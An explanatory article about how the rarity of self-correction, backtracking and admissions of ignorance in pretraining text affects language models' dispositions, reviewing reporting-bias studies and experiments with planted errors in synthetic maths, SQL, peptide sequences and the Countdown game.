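# How rare behaviors in pretraining text shape what language models tend to do

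## How models learn from text, and what text leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers build these models in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. In this stage, the network works through a corpus (a body of text, mostly web pages, books and computer code) and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model will write a plausible second half for a recipe or forum argument when given the first half, but it has not been trained to act as an assistant.

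Post-training is all training after pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes an output more likely if it receives a reward, for example for solving a maths problem correctly or being preferred by a human rater.

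People value advisers who admit mistakes, change their minds, say "I do not know", and decline some requests. Language models seem to do these things less readily than they produce fluent answers. People also seldom write these things down, which might explain the difference. This explanation is hard to test, partly because "rare in text" can mean two different things, and partly because the later stages of training could also explain the difference.

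What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. A model has a capability if some prompt brings the behavior out. Its disposition is how often the behavior appears, unprompted, in situations that call for it. For example, in *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a puzzle about nested boxes and asked for the weight of one of them. GPT-4o overlooked a box in its first step and answered 80 pounds. When the user replied only that the answer was not correct, GPT-4o reworked the sum and reached the right answer, 120 pounds. So GPT-4o had at least part of the capability but did not use it on the first pass. Other requests to check the work could leave its answer unchanged.

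### What pretraining aims at

At every position in the corpus, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it was 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. If writers follow a phrase with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the network minimizes its average loss by predicting exactly those percentages. Statisticians call this density estimation, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats it as the basic goal of pretraining, in which the base model approximates the distribution of its training text.

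The training goal does not account for whether a behavior is good. A base model that fit its training text perfectly would hedge and backtrack as often as writers do in print, which is a poor sample of what people do.

### What writers leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used "reporting bias" to mean the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared 369,000 times and "was on time" 24,000 times. "Won the race" outnumbered "lost the race" by more than six to one, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. A program that extracted general facts from text recorded almost a million times that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 times that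 a person may have a spleen.

Gordon and Van Durme explain these omissions using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers rarely mention that people breathe, for example, because readers already know it. Gordon and Van Durme add that writers choose what will interest their readers, so the bias varies by genre. Sports pages, for instance, overreport matches.

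These counts concern facts about the world. Applying the idea to behaviors takes an extra step, because a writer who deletes a wrong sentence has a different motive from one who leaves out something obvious. The effect on the corpus is similar, though.

Deleted drafts are probably the clearest example of what text leaves out. Ye and colleagues conjecture that models fail to correct themselves mid-answer because their training text contains almost no examples of it, since people who notice an error while writing an article delete the line. Three years earlier, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly in *PEER* that writers draft, take suggestions and revise, while language models are trained "to generate only the final result".

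Keystroke logs record the revisions that a finished text leaves out. *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* reports that drafting involves "significant amounts of backspacing" and interprets this as false starts and sentence-level revision. Public records of the writing process are scarce. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) presented *The KLiCKe Corpus*, with keystroke logs for around 5,000 argumentative essays, as a large collection for the field, but it is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

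Wikipedia is the main exception, since it keeps every version of every article, often with a comment on what changed. Schick and colleagues trained their editing model mainly on those histories because web crawls rarely capture successive versions of a page. To clean the data, they filtered out edits that someone later reverted. This was a sensible way to remove vandalism, but it also removed many cases of one person undoing another's mistake.

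Text leaves out reasoning as well as mistakes. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and intermediate steps that might lie behind each passage of a mathematical web corpus, then continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded text. The model scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw text. A comparison model trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the same material scored 19.4%, so most of the gain came from having a stronger model rewrite the text, and about six points came from inserting the thoughts between the original passages. The result shows that what text omits can matter for a capability. It doesn't show whether restoring omitted reasoning makes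 a model more likely to backtrack, because the inserted thoughts filled in steps and GPT-4o-mini wasn't asked to include false starts.

People's ignorance shows up in text even less often than their mistakes do. Someone asked a question in person has to say something, and "I don't know" is often the honest reply. On a public forum, no particular reader has to answer. A thousand readers who don't know the answer may move on without posting, leaving only a reply from the one person who knew it, or thought they did.

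Scientists publish their changes of mind somewhat more often, but still seldom. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists, of whom 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own published findings. The loss of confidence was on public record in only 17% of those cases. Asked why they had kept quiet, 68% said they didn't feel sure enough, 46% that the finding had attracted little attention anyway, and 33% that they worried about coauthors' feelings. The respondents came through social media and mailing lists and do not represent scientists in general, so the percentages are rough. When scientists did go public, they mostly used a later paper, a conference talk or a social media post with no direct link to the original article. This matters for a model that learns from documents, because the original article still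 makes the claim confidently and doesn't mention the later doubts.

*AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* (2026), by the historian Ada Palmer and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, points out that models learn from writing and from scripted film and television, but have almost no access to unscripted conversation, which makes up most of the language people produce. For example, a flame war stays online for good, while the phone call in which the two people make up leaves no record. Palmer and Schneier also recall from teaching that students' first statements of an idea are usually vague and unsure, which they consider healthy. Historians have met the same problem with surviving texts. Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which has led people to overestimate how much Romans in general cared about theirs.

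Palmer and Schneier wrote an opinion essay and did not measure any model. They cite a few exchanges with ChatGPT as evidence of how chatbots talk, along with a University of Coruña study, which found that machine-generated language has a narrower vocabulary and range of sentence lengths than human speech. The essay is persuasive about what is missing from the record, but whether models end up with the same gap is a separate question.

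### Whether models inherit the gaps

Findings on whether language models inherit text's skewed picture of facts have changed as models have grown. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people for the typical colors of 521 common objects and compared their answers with the colors that text mentions and the colors that language models predict. The models' predictions matched the skewed text more closely than they matched human perception. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that pretrained models did fairly well on ordinary events that go unmentioned, but overestimated very rare ones, which amplified the bias in their corpus. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put similar color questions to much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM,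 and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

In newer work on images, scale helped less. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that in LAION, a web collection of billions of image captions, only 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation and 0.2% a relation in time. Models that learn to match images to captions did badly on all three, and more data or more parameters barely helped.

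Size helps with the color of a banana but not with "before" and "after". Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is because colors combine simply. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can assemble the uncommon case from common ones. "Before a game" and "before an exam", however, have little visual content in common.

They also showed that writers omit these details mostly out of habit, not because they are difficult to describe. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the standard instructions, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% a relation in time. When they explicitly asked for these details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Adding the missing material to training helped modestly. Fine-tuning one model on data in which 39% of examples involved counting raised its counting score from 49.8 to 54.4, compared with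 50.7 for the same amount of ordinary data. Several commercial models from 2024, whose training data is secret, did far better than the open ones on space and time, but much less well on negation.

Rarity poses an added difficulty for dispositions, beyond its effect on what models know or can work out. A large model can infer from a handful of medical pages that people have spleens, because the truth of that fact doesn't depend on how often anyone mentions it. But pretraining teaches a model to match how often corrections follow errors in the text, so making the model larger brings it closer to that frequency, however low it is.

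### Two ways of being rare

A behavior's overall rate is how often it appears in the whole corpus, and its conditional rate is how often it appears in the situations that call for it. An invented corpus shows why the difference matters.

Suppose that a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, that 10,000 of them contain a visible error, and that the writer corrects the error in 100 of those. The overall rate of correction is 1 in 10,000, but the conditional rate, given an error, is 1%. A model that fits this corpus perfectly therefore leaves 99% of errors uncorrected, as the writers did.

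Now suppose that the model falls short and predicts a correction after only 0.1% of errors. Write *p* for the true rate and *q* for the predicted one. The extra loss for each error is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.001, the first term is 0.023 and the second is −0.009, for a total of about 0.014 nats. One passage in a hundred contains an error, so the added loss averages 0.00014 nats per passage. Halving the probability of a single word that then appears adds 0.69 nats, roughly 5,000 times as much. Fixing a tenfold shortfall in corrections therefore reduces the loss very little, so training may fix it late or, in a small model, not at all.

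Another behavior could be just as rare overall but almost certain after its trigger. For example, the same corpus might contain 100 passages with the words "quod erat", 99 of which continue with "demonstrandum".

| | Correcting a visible error | Completing "quod erat" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the trigger | 10,000 | 100 |
| Passages with the behavior | 100 | 99 |
| Overall rate | 0.01% | 0.0099% |
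| Conditional rate | 1% | 99% |
| Extra loss per trigger if the model predicts a tenth of the true rate | 0.014 nats | 2.2 nats |
| The same loss averaged over all passages | 0.00014 nats | 0.00022 nats |

In the bottom row, the pressure to learn the Latin tag, averaged over the corpus, is only about one and a half times the pressure to learn the corrections. But a model that has fully learned the Latin tag completes it 99% of the time, while a model that has fully learned the corrections makes them just 1% of the time. A low overall rate can slow learning, but the conditional rate determines how often even a perfect learner produces the behavior. A program that always picks the most probable continuation would never make the corrections, because their probability is only 1%.

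The same behavior can have a high conditional rate in one setting and a low one in another. A correction nearly always follows the newspaper heading "Corrections". A model can learn from such columns how to word a correction but still hardly ever correct itself partway through an answer, in which case it has the capability without the matching disposition.

The invented 1% is not far from a measured rate. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, had researchers send stories from ten American newspapers to people named in them and ask about errors. Slate reported that these people found factual errors in 1,220 stories, of which the newspapers had corrected 23, just under 2%. Although 130 people said they had asked for a correction, only four corrections followed. Maier (2009) notes in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* that most American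 editors and reporters nevertheless believe a correction "always" follows a detected error.

Maier relied on sources to judge what counted as an error, and most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title. For a language model, the relevant correction rate is probably lower still, because a newspaper prints its correction on another day and another page, and the original story still contains the error. However, a reader usually couldn't have spotted a wrong age, and a model can't learn from an error that nothing in the text reveals. Conditional rates are therefore hard to measure in general, because it is easy to search a corpus for corrections, but counting uncorrected errors requires someone who can recognize each one.

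If a behavior never appears in a given situation in the training text, a model would be expected never to produce it there. *Reviser* (2026) comes close to testing this with models that write through editing actions, including deletion. The researchers planted a mistake as if the model had just typed it, then measured how likely the model was to delete it next. Models trained without examples of self-correction never did, though they could delete text at every step. Models trained with such examples deleted a repeated token with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, and deleted a stray token of the kind seen in training about half the time. They deleted a wrong but plausible word with a probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.04 for a correct word. The models therefore learned to delete mistakes from the examples, but mostly the kinds of mistakes the examples covered.

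### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a base model shows a behavior about as often as its training text does in situations described similarly, so it has only a weak tendency toward behaviors that are rare in those situations. The second part of the hypothesis is that post-training leaves this tendency weak unless it includes examples of the behavior or rewards it.

The same weakness has at least three other explanations. Polished text may imply an expert author who would not have made the mistake, so a continuation in the same voice includes no admission of a mistake. Developers may choose clean, finished answers as fine-tuning examples, whatever the corpus contains. Or human raters and automatic tests may penalize the behavior. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues this about tests on which guessing has a better expected score than answering "I do not know".

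The most direct test is to train two models on text that differs only in the conditional rate. If the hypothesis is right, adding corrections after errors should make a model correct errors more often, while adding the same number of corrections under newspaper headings should have little effect. Both models need text of the same amount and quality. Otherwise, an improvement could come from the extra material alone, as much of the improvement did in the experiment with inserted thoughts.

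It is easier to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. If the base model already lacks the behavior, raters and tests can't have removed it, though they may keep it from appearing later. If the base model shows the behavior and the assistant doesn't, the corpus didn't cause the absence, and the next step is to find which stage of post-training removed it.

The amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out a behavior also helps show whether the model already had the capability. If a few hundred examples are enough, it most likely did and lacked only a cue to use it. If light fine-tuning fails but changing the pretraining data works, as Ye and colleagues found with synthetic maths problems, choosing different fine-tuning examples would not be enough to close the gap.

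Testing the expert-author explanation requires a different manipulation, in which the error stays the same but the person who appears to have made it changes. If a model corrects a mistake in a student's homework but not the same mistake in its own answer, an overall shortage of corrections in the corpus can't fully explain the behavior, though it may contribute. Teachers often correct students in print, while authors rarely correct themselves, so how often a mistake is followed by a correction depends on who made it. The two explanations therefore partly describe the same statistics.

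## Correcting a mistake at once: an experiment in synthetic maths

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers need to know where every error in a corpus is and whether a correction follows it, which nobody knows for the web. Ye and colleagues instead wrote a program that generates maths puzzles with worked solutions, and trained small models only on its output. They could insert errors and corrections at any rate they chose, and a second program could check every line the models wrote.

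### Puzzles with planted errors

The puzzles, called iGSM, imitate primary-school word problems. Each describes a set of quantities that depend on one another, and the solution works them out one at a time. To keep the sums easy, all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 22. The hard part is the order, because a solver can compute a quantity only after computing everything it depends on. Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, much shorter than the real ones:

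> Each desk holds 9 pens. Each bag holds 8 more pens than each desk. The number of bags in each room equals the pens in a desk plus the pens in a bag. How many bags does each room have?

A correct solution runs as follows (9 + 17 is 26, which becomes 3):

> Define desk's pens as d; so d = 9. Define bag's pens as b; so b = 8 + 9 = 17. Define room's bags as r; so r = 9 + 17 = 3. Answer: 3.

The most common mistake that models make on these puzzles is to skip a step. A model might write "Define room's bags as" before it has worked out the pens in a bag. It can't delete those words, so it usually carries on and makes up a value. Ye and colleagues planted mistakes of this kind in the training solutions and followed each one with a special token, BACK, which marks the sentence as abandoned:

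> Define desk's pens as d; so d = 9. *Define room's bags as BACK.* Define bag's pens as b; so b = 8 + 9 = 17. Define room's bags as r; so r = 9 + 17 = 3. Answer: 3.

The false start stops before any calculation, so the training text never contains a wrong sum. A model trained on this narrow kind of error learns to abandon a step it has just named, which is easier than finding a mistake several lines back.

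The retry rate is the probability that the program inserts a false start before a given step. After each false start, the program inserts another with the same probability. At a retry rate of 0.5, half of the steps have at least one false start and a quarter have at least two, for an average of one per step. At 0.2, the average is one for every four steps.

The models used the design of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer network from 2019 with roughly 120 million parameters. For the easier of two puzzle families, they trained on about 39 billion tokens. Puzzles in that family needed at most 15 arithmetic operations in training and up to 23 in the tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the strongest OpenAI models when the work began, failed on these puzzles when they needed more than 10 operations, even with worked examples in the prompt.

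Every model trained on the same number of tokens. False starts make solutions longer, so a model trained on them got through fewer puzzles than one trained on clean solutions. Ye and colleagues also kept a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) that they had tuned for the clean data. Both choices favored the model trained on clean data, which makes better results from the other models more convincing.

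### Detecting a mistake and fixing it

Ye and colleagues first examined models trained only on correct solutions. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input, to predict whether the quantity the model had just named was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities in the puzzles, but about 60% of the time on those the model had wrongly started to define. Their earlier paper on the same puzzles gave this second figure separately for the easier family of puzzles (70–77%) and the harder one (57–67%).

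So the model's activations often contain the information that a step is wrong, although its training text never included a wrong step. Ye and colleagues call this a "regretful" pattern. The word is a metaphor, since a probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. They suggest that the model still makes the mistake because of timing. Before it writes a quantity's name, it has to choose among all the quantities in the puzzle. Afterwards it has to work on only that one, and a missing input becomes easier to detect.

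The probe's 60% accuracy on these mistakes is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Ye and colleagues argue that it should be compared with the probe's 99% accuracy elsewhere, because the probe labels these mistakes "ready" far less often than it does valid steps. This reasonably supports the claim that a signal exists, but the probe still misses about two in five mistakes, which are the only cases where a correction would help.

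In the next experiment, the probe checked each sentence as soon as the model wrote it. If the probe flagged an error, the program deleted the sentence and had the model write another by sampling from its predicted probabilities, up to ten times per puzzle. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles of the easier family rose by about two percentage points. The gain was much larger when Ye and colleagues replaced the probe with a perfect checker and allowed 50 retries.

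| Training and method | 23-operation puzzles | Average over all test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78.3% | 91.8% |
| Correct solutions, rewriting when the probe flags an error | 80.2% | 93.2% |
| Correct solutions, rewriting when a perfect checker flags an error (up to 50 times) | 90.3% | 96.6% |
| Retry rate 0.05 | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| Retry rate 0.1 | 81.7% | 94.9% |
| Retry rate 0.2 | 88.3% | 96.2% |
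| Retry rate 0.5 | 94.5% | 97.5% |

The bottom four rows show models pretrained on false starts and corrections, with no probe or checker. At a retry rate of 0.5, accuracy on the 23-operation puzzles rises from 78% to 94%. Most of the benefit is on puzzles longer than those in training; the clean model already scored over 99% on 15-operation puzzles.

Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting errors is easy and that correcting them is a separate, harder skill. They conjecture that a model has to revise its internal computation to find another way forward, and that resampling is a poor substitute. Their table only partly supports this. With a perfect checker, resampling works about as well on average as pretraining at a retry rate of 0.2, so the clean model can usually produce the right step when a reliable checker prompts it to try again. Much of its difficulty may be in detecting real mistakes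 as they happen, which is where the probe was weakest.

### Why training on errors did not produce more errors

The models made fewer mistakes than might be expected after training on text full of them, given that pretraining teaches a model to match its text. At a retry rate of 0.2, they wrote BACK fewer than 0.3 times per puzzle, even on long puzzles. At 0.5, they wrote it two to four times per puzzle, far less often than the one false start per step in their training text.

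The reason is how a program picks words from a model's predictions. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step at which two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not. At a retry rate of 0.5, the two right choices have a probability of 25% each and the eight wrong ones about 6% each, so a program that picks the most probable continuation will pick a right one. If the model does make a false start, the same program will pick BACK, which is by far the most probable next token because it follows every false start in the training text.

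Masking the errors was unnecessary. Masking leaves the false starts in the text but excludes them from the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to produce them. At a retry rate of 0.5, average accuracy was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it, although masking did reduce the number of retries. The models' solutions were also short, with almost no unneeded quantities.

Raising the retry rate increases the overall rate of corrections but not the conditional rate, because a correction follows every planted error, however common errors are. The results therefore show that more examples of a perfectly reliable pattern help a small model learn it. They don't show what happens when writers leave most errors uncorrected, which is the condition that matters on the web according to the hypothesis. Testing that would require a version in which, say, nine out of ten false starts continue into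 a wrong calculation.

Ye and colleagues also tested corrections that didn't always follow a real error. True errors are hard to plant in real maths texts, so they tried a simpler imitation, in which the false start is a later step from the same solution. Sometimes that step was ready to compute, so the "correction" retracted something valid. At a retry rate of 0.1, this worked slightly better than true errors, with an average accuracy of 95.5% against 94.9%. At 0.5, average accuracy was only 74.6%, compared with 97.5% for true errors. The models trained on imitation errors also retried more often. Corrections of valid steps evidently do little harm when they are rare in the training data, but they do harm when they are common.

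The source of the gain is also somewhat uncertain, because final accuracy doesn't distinguish a mistake the model corrected from one it never made. Each false start in the training data is a labelled example of a quantity that can't be computed yet, so training on false starts could improve the model's first choices as well as its corrections.

### Adding the corrections after pretraining

Developers would rather not repeat pretraining to add one behavior, so Ye and colleagues also tried adding the corrections later. They started with models pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned them on puzzles with a retry rate of 0.2.

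They first used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices, whose size is called the rank. At the lowest rank, average accuracy fell from 91.8% to 85.2%. At the best rank it was 92.1%, or 92.9% with the errors masked, well short of the 96.2% that came from pretraining on the same kind of data. On the 23-operation puzzles in the table, no LoRA model beat the original 78.3%. For the easier family, LoRA training used as many tokens as pretraining had, so lack of data doesn't explain the shortfall. At the lowest rank, masking the errors raised accuracy to 90.5%, recovering most of the loss, which suggests that a model given a small update learns the false starts more readily than the recovery from them.

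Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did work. It reached an average of 96.9%, slightly above pretraining with corrections from the start. However, the fully fine-tuned models had twice as much training in total, and models given the same amount of training entirely on puzzles with corrections did about equally well. Ye and colleagues reasonably regard full fine-tuning on this scale as continued pretraining.

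Ye and colleagues "strongly discourage" fine-tuning as a way to teach correction and recommend putting the examples into pretraining. This advice goes further than their evidence supports. A model that had never trained on a correction learned to make them once training could change all its weights, so pretraining on clean text did no lasting damage. It is unclear how much data this requires, because they generated as much as they needed and did not look for the minimum.

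The LoRA result may also be due to how LoRA was used. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on larger models pretrained on ordinary text. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on typical post-training datasets, under certain conditions. It did clearly worse when applied only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, even with the same number of trainable parameters. It also fell behind on datasets too large for its added matrices to absorb. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues applied LoRA to part of the attention layers and to the table that turns tokens into numbers. They trained on tens of billions of tokens, with the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. Any of these choices could have held LoRA back, whatever skill the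 model was learning. Rerunning the experiment with LoRA on every layer and a higher learning rate would help show whether they did.

A second experiment seems at first to confirm the result in a model pretrained on real code. In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for about 9,000 training queries, and the researchers added false starts by inserting steps out of order, each followed by BACK. A probe on the original model distinguished right steps from wrong ones with 82% accuracy. After continued pretraining on clean steps, 54.7% of the model's queries were correct. Adding false starts at a rate of 0.2 raised this to 58.7%.

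The gain is smaller and less regular than in the puzzles. On the most difficult questions, accuracy rose from 39.5% with clean steps to 43.3% at a retry rate of 0.3, but fell to 34.6% at 0.4. With LoRA, accuracy ranged from 11.7% to 50.1% depending on the rank, always below the 54.7% from full training on clean data. But Raczkowska and colleagues ran LoRA only on data with false starts, so LoRA may have been worse at learning the SQL task with or without corrections.

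### A language with no way to express an error

Some biological sequences are a purer case of a missing behavior, because they have no symbol for "that was wrong". Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, studied peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A mass spectrometer breaks a peptide into fragments and measures their masses. A model then has to write out the chain from those measurements, using an alphabet of 20 amino acids.

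The researchers added a reflection token to this alphabet. During training, they inserted a wrong amino acid into some sequences, followed by the reflection token and then the right amino acid. They drew the wrong amino acid either at random or from later in the same chain, which gives a more plausible error. They also masked the inserted errors. They trained some models on these sequences throughout pretraining. They pretrained another on ordinary sequences and introduced the reflection token only in fine-tuning.

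The fine-tuned model used the reflection token in 0.0% of test sequences, while the model pretrained with errors in 90% of its training sequences used it in 4.5%. This looks like an extreme version of the puzzle result, because fine-tuning left the new behavior unused.

Even in the pretrained model, though, reflection corrected an error in only 12.7% of cases. The model kept its original answer in 67.8% and changed it without correcting it in the remaining fifth. Keeping an answer can be sensible, and Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the model learned to assess its own answers. The training data may also explain part of this tendency. An amino acid drawn at random is sometimes the right one, and the training sequence then repeats it after the reflection token.

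Averaged over nine species, the share of peptides the pretrained model got entirely right rose from about 52% to 60%. Visible corrections can't account for much of this. If 4.5% of sequences contain a reflection and about one reflection in eight corrects an error, corrections occur in roughly 0.6% of sequences, while the gain is eight percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the gain to reduced memorization. Without inserted errors, the model began to memorize its training sequences, and its loss on new ones rose. The inserted errors changed from batch to batch, which made memorizing harder. Most of the improvement probably came from this effect, which would make the peptide work weak evidence that learning to correct errors improves accuracy.

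The model also missed most of its own mistakes. It got about 40% of peptides wrong but used the reflection token in only 4.5%, although in training the token had followed every planted error. This is probably because planted errors are easier to spot. A model makes its own mistakes where the measurements are ambiguous and the wrong amino acid looks right. The editing models in *Reviser* also had trouble with plausible errors. In a small manual test, Zhang and colleagues picked ten sequences in which the model had missed an error and inserted the reflection token at the right place. The model then corrected two of the ten.

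### From clean corpora to the web

The clean puzzle corpus contains no errors and no corrections, so it has no conditional rate, and a model trained on it has no evidence about what follows a mistake. Web text contains many uncorrected errors, but also forum posts, transcripts and teaching materials in which people correct themselves or others. A web-trained model has probably seen thousands of corrections and may need little help to use them. Consistent with this, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a web-trained model on examples of correction reduced its tendency to leave its own errors uncorrected by 76%.

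Training on the clean corpus can't distinguish the hypothesis from the expert-author explanation either, because every solution in it comes from an author who never makes a mistake. If a model trained on these solutions makes a false start and carries on, the cause may be that it has seen no corrections, or that its training data implies an author who doesn't need them. Adding false starts removes both causes at once, since it supplies corrections and introduces an author who makes mistakes.

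A pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (November 2026) revealed a complication that the puzzles did not. It used two of Alibaba's web-trained Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the paper's usual training method, a model learns from a copy of itself that has access to the worked solution. The pilot replaced 25%, 50% or all of this training with fine-tuning on verified corrections of mistaken partial solutions. The more corrections the models trained on, the better they predicted corrections for new questions. But when they had to continue from a mistaken partial solution themselves, they scored lower at all three proportions than with the usual method.

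The pilot was small, with at most 125 questions and 48 training updates, and more data might have reversed the result. Still, the result contradicts an assumption behind the puzzle experiments, in which models with lower loss on corrections also recovered better from errors. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting a correction that someone else has written. To recover from its own error, the model also has to start the correction unprompted and find the right step.

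## Checking and backtracking in mathematical web pages

Nobody knows where all the errors are in ordinary web text, unlike in Ye and colleagues' puzzles, but a language model can still count how often web pages show someone checking a result or giving up on a failed approach. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical pages. They then trained a model on text that showed more of these behaviors to see whether it got better at solving problems.

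### Four behaviors in a number game

The study began with two models that learned the game Countdown very differently. The player gets three or four numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, using each number once. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' working, shown here with invented examples for that puzzle.

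| Behavior | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result against what the puzzle asks for | "30 − 25 + 4 is 9, and 9 × 3 is 27, which isn't 32." |
| Backtracking | Explicitly dropping one approach for another | "30 + 25 is 55, which is too far off. I'll subtract them instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller steps | "First I'll make something small from 30 and 25, then build up to 32 with 3 and 4." |
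| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to get 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |

Backtracking is a normal part of playing Countdown. Adding 30 and 25 to see where it leads is a reasonable guess, so dropping it doesn't involve admitting an error. This is milder than retracting an answer, and results about one may not carry over to the other.

The two models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, both base models with about 3 billion parameters. Gandhi and colleagues trained them with identical reinforcement learning for 250 steps. The models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting, but no direct reward for checking or backtracking. Both were poor at the game at first. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

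Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed more of all four behaviors than Llama or Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times Qwen's size. The larger Llama generally showed more of these behaviors than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts if Llama's training text contained little backtracking, since a larger model only matches that text more closely.

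Qwen's corpus may have contained more checking and backtracking. Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic maths and code it used in pretraining, as Zhao, Meterez and colleagues point out in *Echo Chamber* (2025), so nobody outside the company can confirm this.

Late in training, Qwen mostly stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. A count of verification phrases would fall, although the model was still testing each combination.

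### A thousand examples

To test whether the behaviors caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on examples before repeating the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote the examples by solving Countdown puzzles under instructions to use only certain behaviors. Of the five sets of 1,000 training examples, one had all four behaviors, one had only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other behavior. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original performance.

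Longer answers alone could have produced the gain by giving the model more room to calculate. To test this, the researchers also fine-tuned models on examples with empty reasoning and on examples padded to the usual length with meaningless filler. Llama then reached only 30–35%, about the same as with no preparation. The empty examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors it had shown before. Fine-tuning on bare answers can therefore suppress a behavior that pretraining had supplied, which bears on one of the rival explanations.

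The most surprising control used only examples in which Claude had reached a wrong answer. Llama learned just as well from these as from correct ones. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors matter more than the correctness of the solutions, which seems right for Countdown. But a failed attempt can still contain sound arithmetic and a sensible search, and the later reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The control therefore doesn't show that models can learn equally well from bad reasoning in general.

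All five sets included backtracking, so it is unclear whether verification alone would have been enough. When the examples contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded.

Since a thousand examples of one game were enough, Llama probably had most of the capability already. What it lacked was the disposition.

### Counting the behaviors in web pages

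Gandhi and colleagues then looked for the behaviors in 200,000 randomly sampled documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web pages filtered for mathematical content. They gave Qwen-2.5-32B example phrases for each behavior and asked it to count the instances in each document. Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even though a mathematical corpus is one of the likelier places to find them.

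The average number of instances per document, the measure used here, is an overall rate. A list of references scores zero, and so does a proof containing an error its author never noticed. The average therefore confirms that these behaviors are rare on web pages, but it doesn't establish the conditional rate, which is how often they appear when there is something to check or correct.

*OpenThoughts* (2025) is a project to build training data for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. To see whether it could find such chains on the web instead of generating them, the project used a text classifier to search DCLM-RefinedWeb, a large filtered web corpus. The closest matches it examined did not resemble these chains, and one began with the title and publisher of an algebra textbook. *OpenThoughts* concluded that the web probably contains few long chains of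 this kind. Short corrections could still be fairly common, because a forum post can include "wait, that's wrong" without several pages of thinking aloud.

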